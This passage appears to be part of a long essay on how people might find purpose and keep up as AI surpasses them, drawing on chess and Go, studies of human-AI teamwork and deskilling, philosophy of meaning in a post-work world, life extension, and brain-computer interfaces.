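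Soon afterwards, engines began to use neural networks, which evaluate positions using patterns learned from a vast number of examples. These engines provide much of what Edwards had been supplying himself. In the fifth world championship, Hans Berliner won 12 more games than he lost. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

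People could therefore still help an engine win at slow chess about 20 years after Deep Blue, but hardly at all by 2023. The string of draws doesn't quite prove that people contribute nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a player who improved slightly on the engine's moves would usually still draw.

In 2018 the writer Gwern Branwen predicted that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because the person would soon become a liability. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relayed this prediction, and a reader objected that chess is weak evidence about other work because it has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players. Gwern replied that, in that case, people should not have used freestyle chess to predict a future of partnership either. His reply is fair, since anyone who found the amateurs' victory in 2005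 encouraging has to give the later draws the same weight.

### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history. Lee said its moves made him question human creativity and realise that he had to study more. He retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was now an entity he could not defeat.

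Other professionals kept playing and improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. To score a move, the researchers used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to simulate 10,000 game patterns. They then compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's best move. A smaller difference meant a higher score.

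The researchers rated a game as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves that did not appear in their records of previous games. Novelty measured this way should fall over time, because each new game uses up some of the possible sequences.

The quality of play in Go hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty also rose, although it naturally tends to fall. Before AlphaGo, a new move was usually worse than a familiar one, scoring 0.61 points lower. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

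The researchers tested whether players had only memorised the program's moves by looking at situations where memory would not help. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, by which point almost every game has reached a position that neither player has seen before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendations.

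Every professional gained access to the new programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of players without them. Still, the programs were probably the cause, because 66 years of near-stagnation ended when they arrived. An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that people improve when they can see how the AI reasons. Modern Go programs make this easy, because a player can try any alternative move and see the program's reply.

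### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go players worked out for themselves what to learn. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford extracted ideas from inside AlphaZero, a program that had become stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. They then tested whether grandmasters could learn those ideas (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025).

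When AlphaZero examines a position, its neural network turns the board into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea such as "gain space" corresponds to a direction in those numbers, so that positions with more of the idea lie further along it. To find new ideas, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. If *z*⁺ is the list of numbers for a position in the chosen line and *z*⁻ the list for the matching position in a rejected line, they looked for a direction *v* with

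*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Many directions satisfy this, so they took the simplest, meaning one that uses as few of the numbers as possible. They worked only with difficult positions, where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Most of the results were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each idea and kept the idea only if this version then did better on fresh examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the ideas that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than two in every 100 original candidates.

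The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh, who became world champion after taking part. Each solved a set of puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages without saying which player was which. The percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

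| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

One of the ideas was to make a small threat that provokes a weakness which matters only much later. In the example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square where most players would have put it at once. The detour seems to waste time, but the pawn's advance leaves the enemy king less safe. Several moves later, that weakness makes a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied the idea solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

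Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson to 24 after it. That is encouraging, but no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson. Some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles in the second set, or from players learning to expect strange, slow moves from AlphaZero in general. The lesson seems to have failed in one case, where a player found AlphaZero's move beforehand but missed a related one afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned the right move in their notes but chose a more conventional one.

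The experiment shows that the best human players can probably learn some ideas from a stronger machine, but not how much they could learn, because the researchers deliberately picked ideas that were easy to teach. The ideas they discarded don't prove that people can't learn most of AlphaZero's knowledge, because many applied to only one position or repeated what players already knew.

### When a person and an AI do better together

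A grandmaster can learn about chess from AlphaZero without making AlphaZero any better at it. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on a separate question, whether people still improve on an AI's work.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

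The average conceals two opposite results. If people were better than the AI at the start, adding the AI produced a team that beat both, by 0.46. If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One group of researchers found both effects with the same AI accuracy and the same experimental design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
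| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong. With the hotel reviews, people did little better than guessing, so they often overruled the AI when it was right.

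Most of these experiments used older AI systems that could only classify or predict, so the same three researchers have built a version of their analysis that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Its October results are much like the earlier ones. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, and 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 result, so it doesn't show that teamwork has got worse.

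These results support the same conclusion as correspondence chess. As AI gets better at a task, the task moves from the first row of the table towards the second, and a person who makes the final decision becomes more likely to do harm than good. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so the systems it covers are probably weaker on average than those people use now.

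One reason not to conclude that people will soon have nothing to add is that in most of the experiments the person and the AI both did the same job, which is a poor way to organise a team. The 2026 analysis found better results where they divided the work, for example by taking different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the tasks that researchers chose to divide may have suited teamwork anyway. In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to give a clear answer.

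The other reason is that the 2024 analysis left out any task that a person or an AI could not do alone, which is often the case in scientific research.

### Whether people lose skills they hand over

People who work with an AI may also get worse at working without one. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video.

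Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began to use such software in late 2021, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. They compared only colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

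Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on the software. However, the study followed no centre that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A later colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues pointed the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls the result reassuring.

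Newer experiments with generative AI don't necessarily settle this, because most of them measure how well people do while they have the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 results can't show what happens to learning or skills over time.

The Go players improved after AlphaGo, which suggests that the way people use a machine matters. Professionals must play tournament games without help, and they compare their moves with the program's afterwards. A doctor using the software sees its marks during the examination and may have less reason to search the rest of the screen. If this explains the difference between the two groups, scientists could protect their skills by attempting a problem before they look at an AI's answer. That would take more time, and a laboratory competing with others might not allow it.

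Losing skills would matter even if the AI were always available. In the hotel-review experiment, the people who could not do the task themselves were also bad at judging when to trust the AI. Scientists who stopped practising could likewise become worse at noticing an AI's mistakes, and would then have less say over what anyone did with its discoveries.

### Why a game may mislead about science

Chess may give too hopeful a picture of scientists' future. Tournaments ban engines because their purpose is to see what people can do, so few people mind that a phone could find better moves than Gukesh. Some philosophers take games as a model for a good life among superior machines. Medical research is different because patients want treatments that work, and would not choose a worse one just because a person discovered it.

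Each game is also a new contest, and two players still have to outwit each other even if engines analysed their opening years ago, whereas a scientific question usually has to be answered only once. A student can enjoy working out a known result, but the result no longer adds to human knowledge.

In other ways, chess may be too pessimistic a guide. Winning is the only goal in chess, so once an engine chooses better moves, a person has no other job to do on the team. Scientists also decide which questions are worth asking and persuade patients to join trials. AI may learn to do much of this too, but the draws in correspondence chess are not evidence that it will.

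Understanding may also be harder in science than in chess. In early summer 2026, Dahlgren (2026) argued in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* that AI's proofs would probably remain understandable, because experts find most of the best chess engine's moves normal and only a few surprising. The Riemann proof counted against that prediction, at least until mathematicians began to explain it. The grandmasters had an easier task, because each puzzle gave them one position with a known best move and they already had names for everything on the board. A biologist trying to learn an AI's theory of ageing might first have to learn concepts that no person had used before.

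## Arguments about whether a life among superior machines would be passive

If AI explains the world with concepts no person has used, scientists may spend their careers studying the machines' work instead of nature. Writers and philosophers described that kind of life long before AI could bring it about. They disagree about how passive it would be, partly because they mean different things by "taking part".

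### The case that people would become spectators

Chiang (2000) imagined such a future in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature* written as an editorial for a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose genes doctors altered before birth, now dominate research and pass their findings directly from brain to brain. Human journals print translations that puzzle even their most brilliant readers. Some human scientists have given up, while the rest decipher old metahuman papers, take appliances apart to learn the physics behind them, and watch a particle collider under the Gobi Desert with a detector they don't understand.

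Sceptics in the story compare this to Native Americans trying to smelt bronze when European steel tools are easy to get. The editor replies that interpretation still adds to human knowledge, and that ordinary researchers might spot uses the metahumans have missed, such as a therapy that gradually raises an adult's intelligence to metahuman level. That defence assumes the metahumans take little interest in other people's problems. An AI built to help people would probably have thought of the therapy first.

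*Science as Hermeneutics* (4 gravitons, 2020) calls the picture "oddly familiar". Biologists already spend much of their time working out what other people's results mean, but they can usually write to those people and understand their answers.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) distinguished a "hybrid scenario", in which people and machines do science together, from an "automated scenario", in which machines do all of it. Hybrid science is decades old. The philosopher Brandon Boesch recalls in *More-than-human science* that mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson did calculations for the first American space flights, and that computers did most of them by the moon missions. Researchers in hybrid science have to present their models in a form that suits both the computer and the human reader, whereas fully automated science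 would not have to be readable by people.

Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything relevant to whether its result is justified. The process is "essentially" opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was opaque to Levent Alpöge on the day he announced it. Mathematicians have since explained its central argument, so at least that part was not essentially opaque.

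The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether anyone would need people. In *Amputation of Destiny* he discusses the Culture, a society in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Its citizens live in perfect health for about 400 years while superintelligences called Minds run everything. Banks wrote that the Culture could satisfy every desire from within except "the urge not to feel useless", so it sends missions to help less advanced societies. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this work faster and better too. He compares the citizens to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who help the lion Aslan defeat a witch he could have beaten alone. He argues that inventing small roles for people would not be enough to give their lives meaning.

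In December 2025 the computer scientist Julian Togelius objected, on more personal grounds, that automating science takes away what researchers love. This would be a loss even if the machines explained everything perfectly, because someone who enjoys looking for an answer loses that pleasure when a machine finds the answer first.

### Being first, understanding and mattering

These arguments often conflate three claims: that people would not be the first to discover anything, that they would not understand the discoveries, and that nothing they did would matter. Each can be true without the others. A teenager who works out for herself why there are infinitely many primes understands the proof completely, even though it was discovered more than 2,000 years ago. Alpöge and Claude were the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge did not understand parts of the proof. A father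 who comforts a frightened child discovers nothing, but his being there matters to the child.

| Argument | People would not be first | They would not understand | They would not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang | Illustrates it | Illustrates it, though people decipher some old work | Leaves it open |
| Humphreys | Supports it for automated science | Supports it where a process is essentially opaque | Does not address it |
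| Yudkowsky | Assumes it | Does not address it | Supports it |
| Togelius | Assumes it | Does not address it | Supports it for people who live for research |

The claim that people would no longer be the first to make discoveries has the most evidence behind it, since AI is already ahead in much of mathematics. This change would also be the easiest to live with. It would be a serious loss for researchers, but most people never discover anything new to science, and few of them feel like spectators because of it.

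The most serious claim is that people would not matter. It doesn't follow from the other two without the further assumption that an effort matters only if nobody else could have done the job better. Nobody applies that rule today. Average surgeons are needed to save lives because the best surgeon in the world can't be in every hospital. But an AI can run as many copies as there are computers to hold them, so this reason for needing less skilled people could disappear, and if people still mattered, it would have to be for other reasons.

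### Losing a job and losing the point of effort

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) looks for those reasons in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. He distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary, which Hammerton (2024) sets out clearly in a review of the book.

Shallow redundancy means that machines do all the paid work. An accountant who loses her job to AI can still go running to get fit and study Italian so she can talk to her neighbours. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could largely solve this problem.

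Deep redundancy means that machines can also deliver what a person tries to achieve in her free time. Tiny robots could condition her muscles while she sleeps, and an AI could edit her brain so that she wakes up speaking Italian. Running and studying would then get her nothing she couldn't have without them. Raising children might be affected too. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents could end up "slightly harming" a child by doing the job themselves, because an AI would do it better.

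In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical necessity to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He then listed what might give life value without that necessity. People could have far more pleasure than they do now, and could take it in beauty or in understanding truths. He thinks critics dismiss the value of pleasure too quickly. People could also create what he calls artificial purpose by setting themselves arbitrary goals, as golfers do, and ruling out technological shortcuts.

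Other purposes would come from other people. If Anna wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Anna to do something herself, she has a reason to do it that no machine can fulfil for her. Likewise, a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping up its traditions. Bostrom also expects people to notice subtler values, such as honouring their ancestors, once urgent problems no longer take up their attention. He compares these values to stars, which are there all day but visible only after sunset.

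Spectators can have pleasure and contemplation, so neither answers the worry that life would be passive. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in Bostrom's utopia could hardly do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but says Bostrom never shows how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure.

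Purposes that come from other people are a better answer, but some of them look like make-believe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a scheme in which one person vows to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. The climb would then prevent real sadness, but Alexander finds this sort of solution "a little gimmicky".

One way to tell real purposes from invented ones is to ask whether anyone would still want the effort if everybody already had plenty to do. The vow to climb Everest fails this test because its only point is to give the climber a purpose. A wedding speech passes because the couple want to hear what their friend thinks of them, however busy he is. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, noted that they might be disappointed if the friend let an AI write it, even if the
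result was good. Much of family and community life passes for the same reason, and superintelligence would not change that. But most of it has little to do with discovery, so it would not console a scientist who wanted to find something out.

### Games and chosen difficulty

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people freed from all necessity by machines would play games, and that this would be the ideal life. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in Milburn, *How to stop getting played*). A game has a goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there. Players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible.

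Under this definition, almost anything becomes a game once a machine can do it for you. The philosopher John Danaher calls such activities "games by default" on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), and includes scientific research among them. Chess, by contrast, is a game by design and would be one in any society.

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues for retreating into a life of games, family and friendship while machines pursue knowledge and relieve suffering. Danaher's main argument is about craft. Hardly anyone now needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand, but a smith can still devote decades to doing it well, and may do it better without having to sell the result. Danaher accepts that games are trivial, in that winning one neither adds to human knowledge nor improves the world. But he argues that they are still real, because players gain real skills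 and friendships and feel real joy and frustration.

The example of the smith answers the charge of passivity well, since a smith at the forge is actively working. It also partly answers the charge of make-believe, because his skill is real. But the world would get on just as well without his swords. Work of this kind might be enough for someone who loved research mainly as a puzzle, but it would not satisfy someone who became a biologist because her mother died of cancer.

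Games might also stop being fun. Alexander imagines a computer that can use a weightlifter's genes and training to predict exactly how much she will lift. People still watch chess matches although engines judge every move better than the players do, which suggests that suspense can survive a good deal of machine knowledge. But chess engines can't predict which player will make a mistake, and weightlifting may have less uncertainty of that kind.

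The philosopher Christopher Yorke worries instead that people with endless hours to study chess would exhaust it. Danaher replies that a machine's solution to a game might be too complicated for anyone to learn, and that people could invent new games when they tired of old ones. Being unable to understand everything would then be an advantage, because it would keep some games interesting.

### Reasons to go on doing science

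Boesch values science for its results and also for developing the intellectual capacities of the people who practise it, which he considers good in itself. "We don't learn new things or write essays just for the final product," he says in Morningside University's *Dr. Brandon Boesch Publishes Essay on AI in Science in Aeon Magazine*.

School essays suggest that people can do real work even when nobody needs the result. A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War doesn't need another one on the subject, but nobody thinks the pupils are only pretending to work. The comparison is limited because schools also prepare pupils for work that other people will need. If machines did all that work, learning would have to be worthwhile for other reasons.

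Pursuing understanding is less likely to count as make-believe than pursuing discovery. If you want to understand why the primes are spread as they are, it doesn't help that a machine already does, just as someone else's meal doesn't feed you. Deep redundancy weakens this argument. If an AI could put the understanding directly into your brain, you wouldn't need years of study to get it, and studying would become a game by default.

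In *Science with ASI*, Ibn Hamid imagines an oracle that says the Riemann hypothesis is true but gives no reason, and another that supplies a proof full of unfamiliar ideas. In either case, he says, most mathematicians would still want to understand why it is true. The machine-written proof that arrived in November 2026 was close to his second case, and mathematicians reacted much as he expected. He concludes that people will always have a crucial role in understanding discoveries, asking new questions and finding other routes to the same answer. But AI drafted many of the explanations of the Riemann proof, and it could learn to ask good questions too. His argument gives people a lasting reason to study what machines find, but it doesn't show that the machines will need their help.

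He also believes the universe will always contain problems that even a superintelligence hasn't solved, though he admits he can't prove it. If he is right, science will never be finished. But a superintelligence would have tried and failed to solve many of the remaining problems, and people would be unlikely to solve those.

Evidence from physics suggests that how much people understand of an AI's designs depends partly on how they build the AI. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs by Krenn's group that designed quantum experiments no physicist had been able to find. It usually took weeks to work out why a design worked. The group then built Theseus, which represents each experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes whatever isn't essential. People can usually understand these designs immediately. In one case the researchers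 saw why a design for linking simple quantum systems worked and extended the idea to more complex systems themselves.

Theseus is a narrow program working on questions that people chose, so its results don't show that a superintelligence's ideas would be as easy to simplify. They do show that a discovery people can't understand at first can sometimes be made clear to them. In Humphreys's automated scenario, someone would still have to ask for results in a form that people could follow.

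The problem is harder when people's efforts have consequences. Danaher points out that if self-driving cars become safer than human drivers, people may have a duty to stop driving. By the same reasoning, a biologist who asked an AI to hold back a cure so that she could look for it herself would be letting patients die for the sake of her career. People may therefore have to leave the most important work to machines, and may be free to take their time only on work whose results matter to nobody else.

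Yudkowsky's answer is to keep superintelligences from competing with people. He would start with one that has no consciousness, so that people remain the main characters. An unconscious AI could still answer every question first, so it would also have to leave some questions to people. In medicine this would lead to deaths, but few people would suffer if nobody asked an AI about a certain family of equations for 50 years.

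If some unsolved mathematical problems were kept from AI, a mathematician who solved one would make a real discovery, because no person or machine had known the answer. That is better than rediscovering a result that an AI has already stored. But one impatient person with access to the AI could spoil a problem for everybody by asking it for the solution, so people would need to agree on which problems to reserve and find a way to enforce the agreement.

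Bostrom also briefly mentions zones where the machines would not intervene and a climber who fell could die. Alexander asks whether the law should allow such zones if the climber can't change her mind and call for rescue. People would have to argue about questions like this even if machines had solved every technical problem, so he suggests that politics might remain a source of meaning. Politics would not count as make-believe as long as people's decisions took effect.

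### Whether a very long life would become tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that living forever would be bad for reasons unrelated to machines. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes his account of Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at a biological age of 42 for 300 years, and her life has come to "boredom, indifference, and coldness".

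Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. Someone who wants to finish a book or see her children grow up has such a reason, because she must be alive to do it. A hungry man's desire for dinner doesn't give him one, since he wants dinner only if he is going to be alive this evening. Williams thought that someone who lived forever would run out of categorical desires.

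He then posed a dilemma about endless life. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to a person like her will eventually have happened, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, she, as she is now, may have no reason to want that future life.

John Martin Fischer answered in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures, as Against Professional Philosophy (2020) explains. People can keep enjoying a good meal or a favourite piece of music, provided that enough time passes between occasions. Other pleasures run out once a goal is met, so a woman who swims the English Channel to prove she can do it has no need to prove it again. Bostrom similarly argues that by your 200th birthday you might have drunk more than 160,000 cups of tea, and the next could be as good as one you had a century earlier.

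Fischer's reply shows that endless life need not be boring. But repeatable pleasures mostly give people a reason to enjoy being alive, and it is less clear that they replace ambitions. Science might provide something closer to an ambition that never runs out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, a desire that is hard to imagine exhausting.

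Superior machines are a particular threat to a long life devoted to knowledge. If a person wants to make discoveries herself, AI could leave her nothing to discover within a few years, though she would never have run out without it. If she wants to understand what is known, AI gives her more to learn. Whether her long life is empty or full could therefore depend on which she cares about.

The other half of Williams's dilemma is weaker. Most people of 70 no longer want what they wanted at seven, and they don't regard the child as having died. Gradual change over centuries might be no worse, and it could even remove the problem of purpose. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects that his feelings about having a purpose would change greatly over millions of years, and notes that some Eastern cultures already discourage attachment to purpose.

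Radical life extension would also fall far short of immortality. Someone whose risk of death stayed the same as a 30-year-old American's would live nearly 800 more years on average, and could decline further treatment if life became unbearable. Nobody knows how common boredom would be after 300 years. Elina is a fictional character, and everyone around her grew old and died, which would not happen if everybody had the treatment.

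Long life could weaken the urge to do research. Krenn and Champion suggest that knowing they will die motivates some scientists. A mathematician with 700 years ahead of her might keep putting off a difficult problem, especially if an AI could solve it whenever she asked.

### Whether centuries would help people catch up

A longer life makes it more painful to be overtaken by machines early. If a chemist does useful work for 20 years before that happens, those years are almost a quarter of an 85-year life but only 2.5% of an 800-year one. On the other hand, a chemist who loses her role at 60 today has little time to master anything else. With centuries of good health, she could spend 20 years training in another subject, and do so many times.

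Whether a long-lived person could keep up with the machines depends on how fast they make discoveries compared with how fast she can learn. Suppose AI makes enough discoveries each year to fill ten years of human study. The table shows how far behind she would be after a century of full-time study, depending on how many of the discoveries she tried to follow.

| Share of the discoveries she follows | Study needed for each year's discoveries | Backlog after 100 years |
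|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10 years | 900 years |
| One in five | 2 years | 100 years |
| One in twenty | 6 months | None |

If each year's discoveries take a person ten years to learn, living longer doesn't help her catch up with all of science. After 200 years she would have 1,800 years of study left. She could still keep up with a small enough part of it, as scientists do now, while other people followed other parts. Better explanations, from machines or people, would let each person follow more. If they made the material five times quicker to learn, she could keep up with half of it.

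She might catch up completely if discovery slowed. If AI found everything worth knowing in its first century and then stopped, she would finish studying it after 1,000 years, though AI would have discovered all of it first. Someone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would have about an even chance of living that long.

A longer life would help people understand only the discoveries that a human mind can grasp. Humphreys defines ordinary opacity by what a person doesn't know at a particular time, so further study can remove it. Essential opacity comes from the person's nature, so another thousand years with the same brain would not remove it. Nobody yet knows how much of a superintelligence's science would be essentially opaque to people.

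If much of what superintelligent machines knew were beyond human understanding, people would have to alter their own minds to understand it. Yudkowsky thinks they should become more intelligent gradually, over their long lives. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* replied that at least one person would want to do it immediately, and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as a machine would. Even gradual growth would bring back Williams's worry, because the person who finally understood might have little in common with the one who had wanted to.

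## Raising human abilities with implants, genes and brain emulation

People who can't follow a superintelligence's discoveries could try to improve their brains. Several well-known figures in AI think they will have to. Kurzweil expects people to link their brains to cloud computers in the 2030s and to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Elon Musk has said that the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is to create "a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" so that people can live in symbiosis with AI.

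In 2017, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or merge with the machines. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to larger ones. Dean Ball quotes the passage in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* and argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with what AI produces, though he admits nobody knows whether it would be enough.

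Altman uses "merge" loosely. He thought the merge had already begun with phones, social media and search engines, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Nearly everyone has merged in that sense, yet the Riemann proof still baffled mathematicians on the day it appeared. To let people keep up with AI, a merge would have to make them think faster or understand more.

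### Reading speech and movement from the brain

When someone tries to speak, the motor cortex sends signals to the muscles of the mouth and throat. In some diseases the muscles no longer respond properly, but the brain still sends the signals, and electrodes placed among the neurons can pick them up. Matthew Willsey, a neurosurgeon at the University of Michigan, explains in News India Times' *She lost her voice* that an implant can detect the attempt to make a "p" even if no "p" comes out. AI then identifies the sounds, assembles them into words and builds the most likely sentence. Implants that move a cursor decode attempted hand movements in a similar way.

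The best evidence of everyday use comes from Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old climate campaigner with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used his implant for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. In tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got 99.2% of words right, according to VIDAL's *Une interface cerveaumachine utilisable à domicile de manière autonome par un patient*. However, this is only one patient, and his carers needed some training to run the system (Nature Asia, 2026).

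Few people have such implants. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*, and the worldwide total across all companies and universities is probably in the hundreds at most. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, can now play chess on a laptop by thinking about where the cursor should go. The implant sends cursor movements to a computer, so he still has to read a chatbot's answers to his questions, although Vance writes that Arbaugh will have AI fused into his brain.

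Neuralink's rivals want to avoid opening the skull. Synchron threads its device through a blood vessel, which makes the operation easier but leaves the electrodes further from the neurons. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound. The company says it is thinking "in decades rather than years", so this is still a research programme.

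Others promise results much sooner. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that within a couple of years people will mostly talk to AI through their thoughts, using a headband. She had just joined Conduit, a company building this technology, so she has a stake in the forecast. Existing headsets are far behind. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports less than 0.5 bits per second for a commercial headset and about 5 for an ordinary mouse. Conduit hopes to do better by training AI on a huge amount of brain data, which the makers of the older headset did not have.

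### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for implants assumes that the brain has much more to send than the fingers can type. The Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimating that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. To measure a person's rate, Zheng and Meister ask how many different things the person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces two words a second, with about five characters in each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, compared with nearly five if all 26 letters were equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore

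2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Hitting a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing.

People also take in information slowly, so slow fingers can't be the whole explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits a second. The eye, by contrast, can take in more than a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

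The table applies the typist's calculation to brain implants. The speeds for attempted typing come from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026). The speeds for phones, conversation and the two fastest speech implants come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

| How the person communicates | Words a minute | Bits a second, roughly |
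|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Implant, Harrell's speech at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant, speech with a 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 5.2 |
| Implant, speech with a 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

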